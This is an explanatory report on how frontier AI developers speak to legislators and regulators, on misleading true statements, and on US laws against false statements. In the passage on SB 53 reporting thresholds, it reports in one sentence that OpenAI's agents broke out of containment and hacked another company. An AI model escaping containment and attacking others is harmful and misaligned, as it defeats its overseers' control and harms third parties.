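# Candor duties in AI developers' testimony and submissions to legislators and regulators

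## How AI developers speak to legislators and regulators

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often talk to governments. Their executives testify before legislatures, their policy staff write letters on bills and comment on proposed rules, and both meet officials in private. Legislators and regulators rely on these statements because they often have few other ways to find out what the models can do. Critics mostly complain about true statements that mislead officials, and about firms that ask for regulation in one place while resisting it in another.

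In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that regulatory intervention "will be critical" and agreed that tools like OpenAI's should need a license, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Eight months earlier, OpenAI had sent European officials a white paper asking them to drop an amendment that would have classed generators of convincingly human text or images as "high risk", as Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023).

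A senator who heard the testimony could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would welcome binding rules on products like its own. OpenAI's requests in Brussels were relevant to that conclusion, and the press had not yet reported them. On this reading, the company lacked candor, which requires avoiding false statements and also telling people what they need to know so they aren't misled about the matter at hand.

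The innocent reading is also fairly strong. Altman suggested licensing models above some threshold of capability, while the white paper objected to treating GPT-3, a much weaker model, as high risk in itself. A person can hold both views, and can favor regulation without supporting every bill that would regulate AI. OpenAI told Perrigo that EU policymakers had asked for its comments, and in the month of the hearing Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the European law. Legislators also expect companies to argue for their own interests.

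### The laws in dispute

The European law was the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and places its strictest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on high-risk uses. OpenAI disputed whether general-purpose models, which can be put to almost any use, belong in the high-risk category by default. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave these models a separate, shorter list of duties. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

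SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the risk of catastrophic harms, on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build a way to shut the model down before training it, and then to undergo yearly outside audits and report incidents to the state's Attorney General. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

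Newsom signed SB 53, the narrower successor, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It dropped the shutdown and audit requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and mostly requires disclosure. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a yearly framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

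### The channels

An omission does less harm when someone who knows what was left out can point it out before the official acts. The channels differ a good deal in how much opportunity they give for this.

| Channel | Who sees the statement | Can the other side answer? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony, sworn or unsworn (US Senate) | Senators, other witnesses, the public | Yes, if a well-informed critic is on the panel | Transcript or recording online |
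| Written answers after a hearing | Senators first, the public later | Rarely in time | Usually in the printed hearing volume |
| Letters on bills (California) | Legislators and staff; others on request | Only those who get hold of the letter early | In the committee's files, not online |
| Comments on federal rules | The agency and, mostly, the public | Yes, while the comment period is open | Public docket |
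| Mandatory filings (SB 53) | The public for some, state officials alone for others | Only the public part | Confidential part exempt from records requests |
| Private meetings | The people in the room | No | Sometimes an official's note |
| Proxies | Depends on the channel the proxy uses | The argument, yes; the company behind it, hardly | Under the proxy's name |

Testimony exposes developers to more scrutiny than their other communications with legislators and regulators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), Senate witnesses normally file a written statement at least a day ahead, summarize it aloud and take questions, and the committee must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days. Any senator may administer an oath, but most committees rarely ask for one at hearings on legislation; sworn testimony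 is more common at investigations and confirmations. The Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses by custom, so Altman testified under oath. A witness who lies under oath can be charged with perjury, though some false statements to officials are crimes even without an oath.

A critic on the same panel may do more to keep testimony accurate than the oath does. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, testified beside OpenAI's Sam Altman in 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the senator's worry about jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus then remarked that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is", and Blumenthal let Altman speak again. Marcus could catch the omission because Altman's wider fears were already public. Blumenthal had just quoted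 an old remark of Altman's about superhuman machines threatening humanity's existence. No outsider could have caught an omission about OpenAI's unpublished test results in the same way.

After a hearing, senators often send the witness further questions to answer in writing. Altman answered four senators this way after his 2023 hearing, and the government printed his answers in a 2024 volume. A company can review such answers with its lawyers, and no senator is present to follow up. Some replies may never reach the record. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman whether he favored paying artists through something like SoundExchange, a royalty body. He said he did not know it, and she told him to get back to her. The printed volume's table of contents lists no written answer to Blackburn, so any reply Altman sent was not published there.

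A comment letter is a written statement of a company's position on a bill or a proposed rule. Companies and advocacy groups send letters on California bills through a portal on the Legislature's website. These letters are public records, but the Legislature does not post them online. Staff provide them on request, one bill at a time. "I had no idea that the public didn’t have access," Assembly member Greg Wallis told CalMatters (2026). Wallis and Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan each introduced a bill to put the letters online. Lawmakers had killed the proposals by late May 2026, according to KPBS's *What are they trying to hide?* (2026).

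Deadlines further limit the chance to reply. One state committee's policy, the Senate Elections & Constitutional Amendments Committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters*, sets a deadline of the Thursday before the hearing, after which the staff analysis may omit letters. Under such a rule, a critic who first learns of a company's argument from the analysis is too late to have a reply included in it.

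Federal rulemaking is more open. An agency that proposes a rule must generally invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version, and most agencies post the comments on a public site. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, filing freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that were not publicly available. They analyzed 2,664 substantive comments and found that, at equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They conclude that comments alone give little support to the fear that industry swamps regulators with technical material. That seems right for what they measured, but a count of citations does not measure what a developer knows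 and leaves out, and a developer cannot cite test results that it has chosen not to publish.

Filings under SB 53, by contrast, are mandatory. The frameworks and transparency reports are public, though developers may redact the frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. The other filings go only to officials. Large developers must use a confidential channel to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of their models, according to a copy of the bill hosted by the law firm Sidley. The section reproduced at Counsel Stack, a legal database, exempts the reports on internal use and the incident reports from California's public records law. Legislators will get a yearly account of the incidents, with the first due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the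 Business and Professions Code*.

A filing duty also covers only what the law defines as reportable. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

Private meetings leave the least documentation. The European Commission kept a note of its first meeting with OpenAI staff, in June 2022, and Perrigo obtained it through a freedom-of-information request. His article came out on June 20, 2023, six days after the Parliament had voted on its version of the Act, too late for anyone to answer OpenAI's points before that vote. Such a note is also only an official's summary. Perrigo relied on an anonymous Commission source for the impression the meeting left, and the source recalled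 that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

In the United States, companies' lobbying reports disclose how much they spent and on which subjects, but not what they argued. Technology executives were publicly calling for AI regulation in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). AI companies' lobbying spending jumped that quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, and Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These figures don't show whether the lobbyists were asking for what the chief executives were asking for. Documents do sometimes leak. An AI bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaked in October 2026 and put the company on the defensive, according to Gold's *Anthropic's leaked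 AI bill sparks backlash* (2026).

Companies also speak through trade associations, political committees or funded groups that lobby for a company's interests under their own names. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 1047, and the record of the 2023 Senate hearing includes a letter from the Chamber of Progress. An opponent can rebut an association's argument more easily than work out which companies are behind it, since the large developers do not always agree. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with other big technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. If an association had companies from both sides as members, a legislator could not tell from the association's letter where each company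 stood.

### What officials do with the information

Officials use what companies tell them to draft and amend bills and rules, decide how to vote and, later, enforce the result. The amending stage is the easiest to observe. In June 2024 the staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 1047 for the committee's members (*SB 1047*, 2024). The bill then exempted developers who could give reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that this was a catch-22, since a developer has to train a model in order to test it. The staff agreed that the provision made little sense but, presumably contrary to the Chamber's wishes, recommended abolishing the exemption, which left every developer of a covered model under the bill's duties.

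The Chamber had more success with its second complaint, that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses beyond their control. The committee's amendments exempted copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement. The letter thus changed the bill in two directions, both times because staff accepted a factual point about how developers train or release models. If either point had been misleading, the error would have gone into the draft that members voted on.

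The staff also relied on developers less visibly, by using companies' descriptions of their own safety practices to argue for what the law should require. They defended the bill as "not onerous" partly because its risk assessments matched procedures that "these developers already claim to implement." Their use of "claim" suggests that they knew they could verify little of what the developers said.

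Officials do discount what interested parties say. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to build a defensible record for rejecting it. Tran and colleagues also cite a survey of 115 former environmental regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Officials' skepticism is therefore only a partial safeguard. They can discount a company's opinion of a bill without any special knowledge, but to discount its data they need data from another source.

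Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but must first learn of the violation from the company's own filings, an employee's report, or a widely publicized incident.

### Who knows first

A developer learns what a model can do before anyone else because it trains the model and tests it before release. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI and outside testers had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before its release. During that time, only the company and the people it gave access knew the results. Outsiders may never get access to a model that a developer uses internally and never sells, which is presumably why SB 53 calls for separate reports on internal use.

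Officials can check a developer's claims more easily once a model is public. In March 2023 OpenAI told Commission officials that it could adjust the instructions to its AI to make it refuse, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. As Perrigo notes, outside researchers had shown that the right prompts could get ChatGPT past such refusals, so an official who consulted outside experts could have learned how reliable the assurance was. Officials have no such check on claims about an unreleased model or an incident on a company's own servers.

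The committee analysis of SB 1047 opens with a June 2024 letter in which current and former OpenAI staff complained about this imbalance. They wrote that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks and strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in bad rules, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having AI companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, disclose evidence that officials can verify.

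Verification requires people who understand the evidence, and there may be few of them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the SB 53 filings. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

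## What selective emphasis is and how true statements mislead

A developer can mislead an official without saying anything false. Suppose a firm runs ten safety tests on a new model, the model passes five and fails five, and the firm tells a legislator only about the passes. The legislator comes away thinking the model is much safer than the full results suggest. This is selective emphasis, which means choosing true statements so that the audience forms a belief the speaker's full information does not support.

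The definition compares the belief with what the speaker knows. *RCMN* (2026), a paper on misleading public discourse, instead compares the interpretation a message encourages with the one that the relevant evidence and context warrant. By this broader standard, a firm could mislead even if nobody there could have known better. The standard is sensible for studying misinformation but a poor basis for blaming a speaker.

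The academic literature has a close equivalent, "paltering". Schauer and Zeckhauser's *Paltering* (2009) describes a palterer as someone who intends to leave a false impression, and succeeds, without saying anything literally false. Zeckhauser plays tournament bridge, and if asked about his successes, he might say that he had reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship, leaving out that a tenth of the pairs get that far and that he more often does worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) objects that a palter need not succeed, just as a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it. That seems right, so selective emphasis here includes attempts that the official sees through.

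### What selective emphasis is not

Small changes to the example turn it into something else.

| Neighboring case | What the firm does | How it relates to selective emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Says the model passed every test | The firm believes its statement is false |
| Half-truth | Says the model passed five tests, and omits the failures | Overlaps with it: one true statement lacks the fact that qualifies it |
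| Pure omission | Never mentions testing | No statement steers the legislator's belief |
| Honest error | Reports only passes because a contractor has not yet sent in the failures | The firm's information supports the belief |
| Change of mind | Calls the model safe after five passes, then sees the failures a month later | The statement fitted what the firm knew at the time |
| Open advocacy | Presents "our best results" as exactly that | The legislator knows there are other results and can ask for them |

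Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. In one example, John asks his girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary is trying to deceive John, but under this definition she is not lying, because she believes what she says. Some philosophers would still call her answer a lie, and philosophers have long disputed whether misleading is morally better than lying. But Saul notes in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* that all sides accept that the two differ.

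The difference between a half-truth and a pure omission is important in securities law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifying information. SCOTUSblog reports that she compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

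Selective emphasis can also mislead without any half-truth. A witness might spend an hour on a model's medical uses, the size of the safety team and the firm's support for regulation. None of these statements would need qualifying, but the senators might still conclude that testing had gone well.

Silence sometimes counts as a statement. The encyclopedia mentions Eric Luis Meza, a prospective juror in California who stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury. Similarly, when a senator asks executives to raise their hands if their models have failed a safety test, an executive who keeps a hand down has answered "no."

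Speakers can also mislead with true statements through carelessness. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, imagines Fred, a public health official who knows about a shortage of COVID-19 tests. Fred says truthfully that confirmed cases are falling and does not consider that people who don't understand the shortage will probably misread this. Saul calls this negligent misleading, as opposed to deliberate misleading, where the speaker intends the false belief. She also suggests that the care people owe depends on their position. An official at a press conference should check a claim that a bartender might innocently repeat to a friend. A developer briefing a legislature is closer to the official. Fred's remark falls just outside selective emphasis in the strict sense, because that involves a choice, though his audience would have trouble telling the difference.

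A true statement can also mislead when other people use it selectively. Saul's example is Mebane, an expert on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit should appear in certain sets of numbers. In 2006 Mebane wrote that a test based on the law was worth taking seriously for detecting election fraud. In 2020 conspiracy theorists applied the law to the first digits of precinct vote counts, where it does not hold, and Mebane published a correction. Saul thinks the 2006 remark was not misleading in context, but that experts sometimes need to step in when others misuse what they said. A developer is in a similar position when a trade association quotes the developer's test report without the caveats.

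### The arithmetic of the ten tests

In this example, the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before any testing. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, and the results are independent of one another.

The legislator hears that the model passed five tests and assumes that the firm ran five. By Bayes' rule, she should compare how likely five straight passes would be from a safe model and from an unsafe one. The even starting odds cancel out:

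P(safe, given five passes in five tests) = 0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) = 0.5905 / (0.5905 + 0.0313) ≈ 0.95

The firm has five failures to include as well. A safe model fails a test with probability 0.1 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, so the firm's calculation is:

P(safe, given five passes and five failures) = (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵) / (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ + 0.5¹⁰) = 0.0000059 / (0.0000059 + 0.0009766) ≈ 0.006

The legislator is about 95% confident that the model is safe, but the full results support only about 0.6% confidence. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 1.8 and each failure divides them by five, so the firm has left out the more informative half of its evidence. If the firm had mentioned one failure along with the five passes, her confidence would have dropped to about 79%, and two failures would have lowered it to 43%.

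The report misleads her because she mistakes a common result for a rare one. An unsafe model has only a 3% chance of passing five tests out of five, but about a 62% chance of passing at least five out of ten. A firm that kept testing would eventually get five passes, however bad its model was.

Skepticism helps her only somewhat. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the firm ran five tests or ran ten and reported only the passes. The chance of exactly five passes in ten is 0.0015 for a safe model and 0.246 for an unsafe one. The chance that she hears "five passes" is then 0.5 × 0.5905 + 0.5 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.296 if the model is safe, and 0.5 × 0.0313 + 0.5 × 0.246 ≈ 0.139 if it is not. She ends up about 68% confident that the model is safe, which is still far too high.

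If she knows that the firm ran ten tests and reports every pass, she can infer that the unreported tests failed and reach 0.6%. Schauer and Zeckhauser treat this as the limiting case, in which everyone expects the slant, so nobody is deceived and there is no paltering. Open advocacy is innocent for the same reason. But knowing that a company has an interest in the outcome is much less informative than knowing how many tests it ran. Economists use models of strategic disclosure to study when a listener should infer bad news from silence.

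Her skepticism also hurts honest firms. A company that really ran five tests and passed them all deserves 95% but gets 68%. *Truth and Deception* (2026) makes the general point that a literally true message can mislead a receiver who expects a biased one.

The example assumes that every test is equally good. A firm might have a sound reason to set a failure aside, such as broken grading software. If that explained all five failures, the five passes would be the only real evidence and 95% would be the right answer, though the legislator would not know this as the firm would.

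### How speakers and listeners judge it

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) ran two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, or misleading people with true statements, in negotiation. They first checked whether ordinary people could tell paltering from lying and from keeping quiet. A hundred online participants sorted nine examples and got 7.9 right on average.

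In a survey of 184 executives taking a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, 52% said they paltered, or misled others with true statements, in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they told outright lies that often. Nearly a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, while 5% thought so when they lied.

These results call for care because they are self-reports and because Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the paper's data, three of the other four authors say that she helped collect data for the executive survey but not for the paper's other studies. The fourth did not know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

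The experimental results are consistent with the survey. In one experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could either admit the breakdowns or deny any problem. The other could either admit them or reply, truthfully, that the car drove smoothly and had started last week in freezing weather. In the second group, 71% misled the buyer, compared with 55% in the first. The lie offered an 80% chance of a $1 bonus and the misleading reply only 60%, so people gave up expected money to avoid saying something false.

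The true statements deceived listeners about as well as lies did. In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the seller of a piece of land, and the buyer was secretly working with the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use, which the buyer planned. When the buyer admitted this, 92% of sellers believed it. The share who guessed the truth was 3% when the buyer claimed to be planning homes and 8% when the buyer only stressed a history of residential projects. Sellers were willing to accept about $53.6 million from the honest buyer, $46.5 million from the one who stressed past projects and $45.2 million from the liar.

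The sellers then learned what the buyer had really planned. On a seven-point scale, they rated the honest buyer's honesty at 6.0, the palterer's at 3.0 and the liar's at 2.3. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In a separate online study of 155 people, participants rated a palter and a lie as about equally unethical.

People who palter, or mislead by saying true things, rate their own honesty higher than the people they mislead do. In an online negotiation between 98 pairs, researchers told some buyers to avoid a question about their plans by saying something true. These buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to answer directly and accurately paltered anyway. An employee who writes a legislator a letter using only accurate sentences may therefore sincerely think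 it honest, so the writer's sincerity is weak evidence that the letter won't mislead.

In the last experiment, 255 people imagined that they had misled a car buyer with a true statement about the engine. Those whose buyer had asked directly about the engine rated themselves as less ethical (2.7 out of 7) than those whose buyer had only voiced a suspicion (3.4), and felt more obliged to disclose. The paper's abstract presents this as the view of the people misled, but only participants in the speaker's role gave ratings.

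None of the experiments involved legislators or companies. The researchers chose the misleading sentences and always revealed the deception afterwards, whereas deception in politics is not reliably revealed. Rogers and colleagues suspect that paltering is especially common in political discourse, but they did not test this. A company that expects to face the same committee next year may also be more careful than a stranger selling one car.

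### A test with three parts

Three questions help to identify selective emphasis in a statement to an official:

1. What did the firm know when it made the statement?
2. What belief did the statement invite in a reasonable official, given the question and the setting?
3. Would the missing fact have changed that belief?

In the ten-test example, the firm knew all the results, its statement suggested that the model had done well, and disclosing the failures would have reversed that impression. These points are easy to establish only because the example includes the firm's records. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misleading passages in company filings, applies a similar standard. It counts a passage as misleading if, for instance, the passage attributes growth to customer demand but omits that the company booked revenue too early. But its annotators could compare the passages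 with evidence from enforcement cases. Someone who has only the testimony can usually tell what it suggested, but not what the firm knew.

A firm's knowledge is also spread over many people. When judging whether a statement was deceptive, it is reasonable to count what the witness and the people who prepared the statement knew, plus what they would have learned by asking the team responsible. Counting only what the witness knew would reward companies for keeping their witnesses ignorant, while counting what every employee knew would treat honest errors as deception.

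The test leaves out motive because outsiders can rarely establish it, so it also covers what Saul calls negligent misleading. To show that a firm chose its emphasis deliberately, a critic would need further evidence, such as an earlier draft that mentioned the failures.

*Truth and Deception* asks whether a fully informed receiver would have acted differently. For legislatures, it seems better to ask whether the receiver would have believed something different, since a senator may vote with her party even when testimony misleads her. The change in belief should be material, meaning large enough to be capable of influencing the decision. If disclosing one failure alongside five passes would lower a legislator's confidence from 95% to 79%, the omission might not matter for a research grant, but it probably would for a rule about catastrophic harm.

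### Hard cases

Suppose a legislator asks whether a model has failed any safety tests this year, and all five of its failures came last December. "No" is true, but only because the question is badly worded. She plainly wants to know whether the model fails safety tests, and a witness who remembers December can see that. A bare "no" is misleading because it invites her to believe the model doesn't fail them, and mentioning the December failures would correct that belief. If she had asked only how much the firm spends on testing, leaving out the failures would not have invited any false belief about them.

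In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a perjury case, the Supreme Court took roughly the view that the questioner should have asked a better question, and a defender of the witness could say the same here. But better wording does not always prevent a misleading answer. Rogers and colleagues open their paper with a 1998 interview in which the journalist Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton to confirm that he "had no sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. Although Lehrer had asked about the past, Clinton replied in the present tense that "there is not a sexual relationship", which was true because it had ended months before.

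A forecast is harder to judge when the speaker only half believes it. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a securities case, a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were legal, and the federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But the speaker must actually hold the opinion, and a reasonable listener may also take it to imply something about what the speaker knew or had looked into.

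Suppose an executive tells a committee, "We believe this bill will force us to withdraw our model from the state," and the company's own analysts put the chance at 50%. The statement is misleading because it leads the committee to believe that withdrawal is likely, and the analysts' figure would weaken that belief. If the analysts had put the chance at 80%, the statement would pass as ordinary advocacy. "The bill could force us to withdraw" is literally true even at 2%, but committee members would hear a serious warning. In practice the company may have no figure on file, and then nobody can say how far the statement went beyond the company's view. Whether anyone at the company had studied the question still matters, because "we believe" suggests that someone had.

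Internal dissent raises a similar problem. One of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability, and the company did not tell investors about the warning. The Court held that an opinion is not misleading merely because the speaker knows of some fact against it, and sent the case back for the lower courts to consider the omission in context.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that tells a regulator, "We have concluded that the model is safe to release." The regulator would hardly be surprised to learn that one engineer in thirty disagreed. But if the head of the testing team had written that the tests were too weak to support any conclusion, the regulator would see the statement quite differently, and leaving that out would be misleading. Whether an omission misleads depends on who dissented, on what grounds, and how much agreement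 the statement implied. Requiring firms to report every objection would go too far and would give managers a reason to keep objections out of writing.

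## What the general law forbids in statements to officials

Three federal statutes make it a crime to lie to the US government in various settings. They mostly do not cover true statements that mislead, and much lobbying falls outside them even when the lobbyist lies.

### Three crimes

Perjury, under section 1621 of the federal criminal code, requires an oath. A witness commits it by willfully stating something material that he does not believe. A false statement that results from confusion or faulty memory is not perjury. Prosecutors also need more than one person's word against the witness's, either a second witness or other corroboration. The law professor Ira Robbins describes this rule in *Perjury by Omission* (2019).

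Section 1001, on false statements, requires no oath. It covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement, uses a document they know contains one, or conceals a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device." According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it. An executive who suspected that a model had failed its safety tests, and made sure never to see the results, could therefore violate the section by telling an agency that the model had passed.

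Both crimes require the statement to be material, meaning capable of influencing the body that received it, whether or not it did. Several courts have found statements material even though the official already knew they were false.

Each crime carries up to five years in prison. Under section 1001, a company can be fined up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. Courts have convicted companies under section 1001, but rarely if ever of perjury. Correcting a false statement later is no defense under section 1001, though a very quick correction may help show that the statement could not have influenced anyone.

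Obstruction, under section 1505, covers anyone who "corruptly" obstructs or tries to influence a congressional inquiry or a pending agency proceeding. It also carries up to five years in prison. After the Iran-Contra affair, prosecutors charged John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, with obstructing Congress. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that "corruptly" was too vague to warn him that the section made it a crime to lie to a committee himself, as opposed to getting someone else to lie. Congress responded in 1996, as Wallace recounts in *Lying to Congress* (1998), by defining "corruptly" as acting with an improper purpose, which includes "making a false or misleading statement" and withholding information. Obstruction is the only one of the three crimes whose definition mentions misleading statements.

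### The gap for lobbying Congress

Section 1001 applies more narrowly to statements made to Congress than to those made to the executive branch. It covers statements to federal agencies whether they are sworn or unsworn, spoken or written, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *902. 1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001*. For Congress, subsection (c) limits the crime to administrative matters, such as payroll records and financial disclosure forms, and to an "investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee or office of Congress and consistent with its chamber's rules.

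Congress added the limit after witnesses at a hearing on the 1996 amendments warned that a broad rule would discourage people from giving Congress information. The Justice Department's manual says the exception was meant to protect the flow of submissions from constituents. Some members also asked for an explicit exemption for legislative advocacy. In the House debate, published on govinfo, a supporter of the bill assured them that the compromise text dealt with their concerns.

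The scope of the limit is less clear. Representative Bill McCollum, who had proposed it, said that "review" ordinarily meant something a chairman starts as part of oversight or enforcement, and did not include "routine fact gathering or miscellaneous inquiries by committee or personal staff." But Wallace, citing the House report, says that section 1001 applies to all forms of testimony and most correspondence. A hearing held to collect ideas for a bill might or might not be covered. The 2023 hearing at which Altman testified was titled "Oversight of A.I.", which would help a prosecutor argue that section 1001 applied. Altman was also under oath, so the perjury statute applied anyway.

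| Channel | A deliberate, material lie | A true but misleading statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony to Congress | Perjury, and usually section 1001 | Possibly obstruction, if there is an inquiry and an improper purpose |
| Unsworn testimony and written answers | Section 1001, if part of an "investigation or review" | Possibly obstruction, on the same conditions |
| Letters to members of Congress and meetings about a bill | Probably no crime under these statutes | Probably no crime |
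| Comments to federal agencies and meetings with them | Section 1001 | Usually no crime, unless a specific law requires disclosure or the statement obstructs a proceeding |
| Letters and testimony to a state legislature | Normally a matter for state law | Normally a matter for state law |

These statutes apply to a proxy in the same way as to the company it speaks for. A trade association could probably lie to a senator's staff about what a bill would do without violating them, but telling the same lie in a comment to the Commerce Department would be a crime.

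Several courts have applied section 1001 to statements made to state bodies when the matter involved federal money or regulation. The section would not normally cover letters on SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 53 itself now bans certain misleading statements by developers.

Prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare even where the statutes apply, according to Borden's *Submitting a False Statement to Congress* (2018). His examples include a former professional athlete whom a jury acquitted in 2012.

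### The Swiss bank accounts

Samuel Bronston produced films in Europe, and in 1962 his company had 37 bank accounts in five countries. The company later sought protection from its creditors, and Bronston testified under oath at a hearing in 1966. A creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks. He said no, and the lawyer asked whether he ever had. Bronston answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

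Both answers were true. But Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, ending in 1964, with deposits and withdrawals totaling more than $180,000. A listener would naturally take his second answer to mean that only the company had ever had a Swiss account. A jury convicted him of perjury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that he had intentionally given a half-truth instead of the answer the question called for.

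The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction in 1973. It held that the statute punishes a witness who states what he does not believe, but not one who only implies it, a rule known as the literal-truth defense. The justices accepted that Bronston's answers might have been "shrewdly calculated to evade."

The Court put the burden on the questioner because a follow-up question could easily have solved the problem. Bronston was asked about his personal accounts and answered about his company's. An alert lawyer would have noticed and asked again. The justices also worried about honest witnesses, who often give answers that miss the question because they are nervous or have misunderstood it. If juries could convict by guessing what such an answer was meant to imply, people might be afraid to testify.

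The defense has limits. The trial judge gave the jury the example of a man who entered a store 50 times but, when asked how many times, said five. The Supreme Court doubted that this answer was even "technically true", since an answer has to be judged against its question. In the ten-test example, a witness who says "two" when asked how many tests the model failed has lied, because it failed five. If the witness is instead asked whether the model failed any tests and replies that it passed five, that is the kind of answer Bronston gave. Lower courts have also refused to acquit witnesses merely because a question was somewhat ambiguous, and juries may consider how the witness understood it.

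A footnote in the opinion matters more for developers than the holding. Fraud law punishes people who create false impressions by selecting true statements, and the Court explained that testimony is different because a fraudster "selects and arranges the representations", while in court the lawyers and the judge control what comes out. A company that writes a comment letter also selects and arranges everything in it, and nobody is there to ask a follow-up question. The Court's practical argument for reversing Bronston's conviction is therefore weak for letters. It is only moderately strong for congressional hearings, where questioning time is short (each senator had five minutes per witness at Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 hearing, as Robbins notes) and the senator may not know enough to spot the evasion.

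### True statements and silence under section 1001

Courts have nevertheless applied a literal-truth rule to unsworn statements too. The leading case on this point and on concealment is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Safavian* (2008).

David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In 2002 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff invited him on a golf trip to Scotland. Safavian asked the agency's ethics office whether he could accept the flight and wrote that Abramoff had "no business before GSA." He did not mention that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two GSA properties. He gave similar assurances to an agency investigator and a Senate committee, and a jury convicted him of concealment, false statements and obstruction.

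Safavian argued that government contracting professionals say someone has "business" with an agency only once there is a contract, and Abramoff had none. The appeals court held that the trial judge should have let an expert testify to that usage. If Safavian meant the word in that sense, his statement was literally true, which would have been a complete defense to the section 1001 charges. The court noted that literal truth may not be a complete defense to obstruction, because a literally true statement can still mislead.

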